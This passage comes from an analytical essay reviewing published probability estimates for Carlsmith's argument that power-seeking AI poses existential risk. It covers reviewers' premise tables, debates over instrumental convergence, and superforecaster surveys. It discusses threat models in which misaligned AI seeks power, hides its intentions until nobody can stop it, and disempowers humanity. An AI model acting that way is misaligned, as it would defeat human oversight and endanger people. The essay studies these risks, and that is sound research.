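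These waystations overlap with Lifland's intermediate state from 2022. Carlsmith doesn't cite the review in his essay on waystations, and Lifland had already credited him with help on that point, so the overlap is poor evidence that the review influenced Carlsmith.

Carlsmith also keeps his question narrow, saying in a footnote that he isn't trying to plan all the way to a good future, or even to safe development of arbitrarily powerful superintelligence. William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) is much broader. He uses "viatopia" for a stage at which society is heading towards a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. It might require very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. To estimate the chance of reaching viatopia, a forecaster would have to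 consider nearly everything that Carlsmith thought too broad for his report. Neither Carlsmith nor MacAskill gives a probability of reaching the states they describe, so their essays don't show whether thinking about such states would raise people's estimates of the risk.

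## The other reviews and the superforecaster survey

Twelve reviewers, including Lifland, have made their probabilities for Carlsmith's argument public. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, one in five million, and Soares gave the highest, more than 77%. Lifland's 30% is the third highest. The median is about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's original 5%. The mean is about 17% because the top three estimates are much higher than the rest.

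The last column of the table divides each overall estimate by the reviewer's figure for Timelines. This gives the risk if APS systems are feasible by 2070.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Overall, given Timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% | >90% |
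| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 16% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 14% |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 20% |
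| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Some entries are hard to interpret. Soares's figures come from the three-premise version of the argument. The second anonymous reviewer may have meant 0.99% rather than 99% for Timelines, and may have misread the Catastrophe premise. Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe, but his figures for the other five premises multiply to 1.7%, so he must have considered it close to certain.

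Dividing by Timelines changes Wallace's position most. His overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but only because he gave APS systems a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If they do arrive, his estimate of the risk is more than twice Carlsmith's, and he moves up to fourth place behind Lifland. The median rises to about 10%. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also had long timelines, but they stay near the bottom, so their optimism must come mostly from the later premises. Now that APS systems look much more likely than these reviewers thought, the last column is a better guide to what still divides them.

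### Kokotajlo on timelines and warning shots

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked with Lifland on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, gave the same figures as Lifland for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. The match is weak evidence for those figures, because Lifland had studied the earlier reviews before writing his own.

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith differed on Timelines and Disempowerment. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, while Carlsmith put the chance of APS systems by then at 20%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they compared estimates of how much more computing power training might need. Carlsmith based his 20% on a 65% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough and a 25% chance that a millionfold increase would be. They agreed that language models would keep improving as developers scaled them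 up, but Carlsmith was less sure that better test scores would amount to an APS system.

Kokotajlo gave Disempowerment 95%, and Lifland gave it 80%. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of optimism about AI depends on warning shots, that there are many reasons suitable ones might never come, and that governments would respond badly if they did.

### Whether many AIs are a danger or a safeguard

Lifland sees the growing number of actors as a danger, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner thought having more of them would make people safer. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's form, which give his views as of July 2021, he described society as a collection of depraved agents that keep one another in check through competition. He expected the same of AI systems, and thought people could use defensive AIs against a rogue one or send the navy to intercept its shipments of chips. He also thought society was far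 too cautious about new technology, citing the suspension of a covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world and people constantly compete with one another. Competition among AIs protects people only if people, or AIs they can control, remain strong enough to compete. He also expected misalignment to be correlated across systems, which is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's 20% for Disempowerment, a figure already conditional on alignment having proved hard. He accepted that weaker AIs might help people find a solution in time, but considered most other ways of restraining misaligned systems temporary.

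Aschenbrenner also halved the Catastrophe figure, to 50%. He thought people would fight a badly misaligned AI and win, so an AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. For example, it might maximise economic output and neglect opera. Carlsmith replied that people would probably lose power because they couldn't stop the AI, whether or not they objected to its goals.

In his 2023 review, Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs. The Alignment difficulty premise allows for both kinds, because some developers may build aligned systems despite the difficulty. Levinstein gave 50% for Disempowerment and 65% for Incentives. With Lifland's figures for those two premises, his six probabilities would multiply to 25%, close to Lifland's total. He also thought that people might hand power to AIs voluntarily, and that humans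 have advantages besides intelligence.

In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that there may be few independent AIs. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. In that case, counting deployed systems would exaggerate both the danger Lifland sees in large numbers and the protection Aschenbrenner sees in them.

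### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, is the main support for Carlsmith's claim that misaligned systems would tend to seek power. It matters most for the Alignment difficulty premise, where the reviewers' estimates range from 0.1% to 95%.

Ben Garfinkel gave that premise 15%. Replacing Lifland's 75% with his figure would reduce Lifland's total from 30% to 6%. In his own answers to Open Philanthropy's form, Garfinkel accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan involves harmful power-seeking. He doubted that this is much evidence about the systems people will actually train. In one of his examples, human feedback teaches an AI to avoid violence and to stay away from the only fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, it walks through other fire exits, so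 it is misaligned, but it remains non-violent and doesn't seek power.

His other example is a toy car that can either keep its engine off or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Most possible objectives favour turning the engine on, since that makes far more paths available. But a trainer who wants the engine off can penalise the car for starting it, and adding more speeds doesn't make this harder.

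Carlsmith worried more that people would reward good behaviour from a system waiting until nobody could stop it than that they would reward visibly bad behaviour. Garfinkel conceded that planning could make AI more dangerous by letting a system work out harmful strategies unseen. Carlsmith admitted that his scenario was fairly specific, and one of his main reasons for optimism was that developers might simply be able to train power-seeking away.

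Thorstad is far more sceptical than Garfinkel. He gave 0.1% to Alignment difficulty and 0.5% to Disempowerment, and these two figures are the main reason his overall estimate is so low. With Lifland's figures for both, his total would be 2.6%. One reader of the reviews wrote that they had "guffawed" at Thorstad's estimate. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone considering millions of possibilities must assign tiny probabilities to most of them. That is true, but a probability of 0.1% still needs strong reasons.

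Thorstad has since published some of his reasons. An earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticised attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that Carlsmith's argument needs a much stronger thesis than its defenders usually state. They have to show not only that power would be useful to many intelligent agents, but that many would probably pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

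He concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If someone assigns ten different rewards to the ten outcomes at random, shutting down will be the best choice only one time in ten, because staying on keeps more options open.

Thorstad objects that designers could exploit the same reasoning by replacing the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If the network were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the states are much the same, in which case counting options predicts little about its behaviour.

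He also argues that the number of bad goals an agent could have had is a poor guide to its actual goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing can help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Each extra crime increases the share of possible preferences that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Garfinkel makes the same point about training with his toy car.

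Thorstad's evidence that training will go well is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a modern model can understand what people mean by a badly worded goal. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with real power, and Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

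Christian Tarsney, another of the twelve reviewers, partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, so he treats the agent as equally likely to value any outcome. If one option keeps open everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

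But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others will prefer the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

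The prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers, where trying to get ahead is risky and requires sacrifices. The thesis therefore depends partly on whether anyone will be strong enough to keep AIs in check, a question on which Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagreed.

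Neither philosopher gives a new probability of catastrophe. Tarsney leaves open whether alignment will be hard, and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Thorstad weakens one reason for assigning Alignment difficulty a high probability, but a probability as low as 0.1% would require strong evidence that alignment will be easy. Carlsmith has since accepted that a case for misaligned power-seeking also needs a broad assessment of how hard it is to control an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. He described the relevant part of his report as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

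### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for more reviews. Twenty-one superforecasters completed almost the same form as the other reviewers. Good Judgment also collected forecasts on three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about the risk of existential catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control.

In May 2023, the superforecasters' medians for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%. Splitting the premises into two groups of three shows where they disagree with Lifland.

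| | First three premises multiplied | Last three premises multiplied | All six multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 21% | 25% | 5% |
| Lifland | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 42% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about the first three premises, and about as pessimistic as Lifland. But they expected people to avoid serious damage, or at least to recover from it. The survey had no question about the chance of reaching a stable, safe state, so it can't show whether Lifland's framing would have raised their estimates.

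The superforecasters also gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, which looks low after the progress since 2023. If it did, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two medians gives 2.4%, more than double the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's argument, although the 2.4% covers 130 more years and doesn't require all six premises.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. This last reason is convincing only if he expected a disagreement this large. By 2023 his estimate was above 10%, at least ten times the superforecasters'.

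He compared himself to some of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting project whose participants debated such risks at length. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Participants still disagreed considerably after the debate.

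### Multiplied and direct estimates

The superforecasters' form had one new question, which explained the multi-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying their six figures gave a significantly different result from estimating the probability directly, and if so, in which direction. Carlsmith's written summary of the survey doesn't tally the answers, but some of the published numbers allow a comparison.

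| | Six premises multiplied | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | a couple of percent |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 1% |

The direct estimate is higher than the product every time, as Soares would have predicted. Kokotajlo's case is the clearest, because he said his real view was more pessimistic than his product for reasons related to the multi-stage fallacy. His 65% is 35 percentage points above Lifland's 30%, and about 21 of those points come from this adjustment rather than from different probabilities for the premises. But he and Soares already believed that multiplying lowers estimates, so they deliberately corrected for it. Garfinkel's direct figure is only a later recollection.

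The superforecasters' fivefold gap could be an artifact of taking medians. Suppose three forecasters assess two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so their median is 9%. The gap is ninefold even though each forecaster multiplied correctly and used the product as their overall estimate.

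Most of the other reviewers' overall estimates, like Lifland's, match the product of their probabilities for the six premises after rounding, which suggests that they got the estimates by multiplying. Lifland's higher figure of 35 to 40% is for a broader question, so it can't show whether working through the premises lowered his estimate.

Even a fivefold correction would leave most of the disagreement in place. The highest overall estimate is still nearly 200 times the lowest when Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer are excluded.
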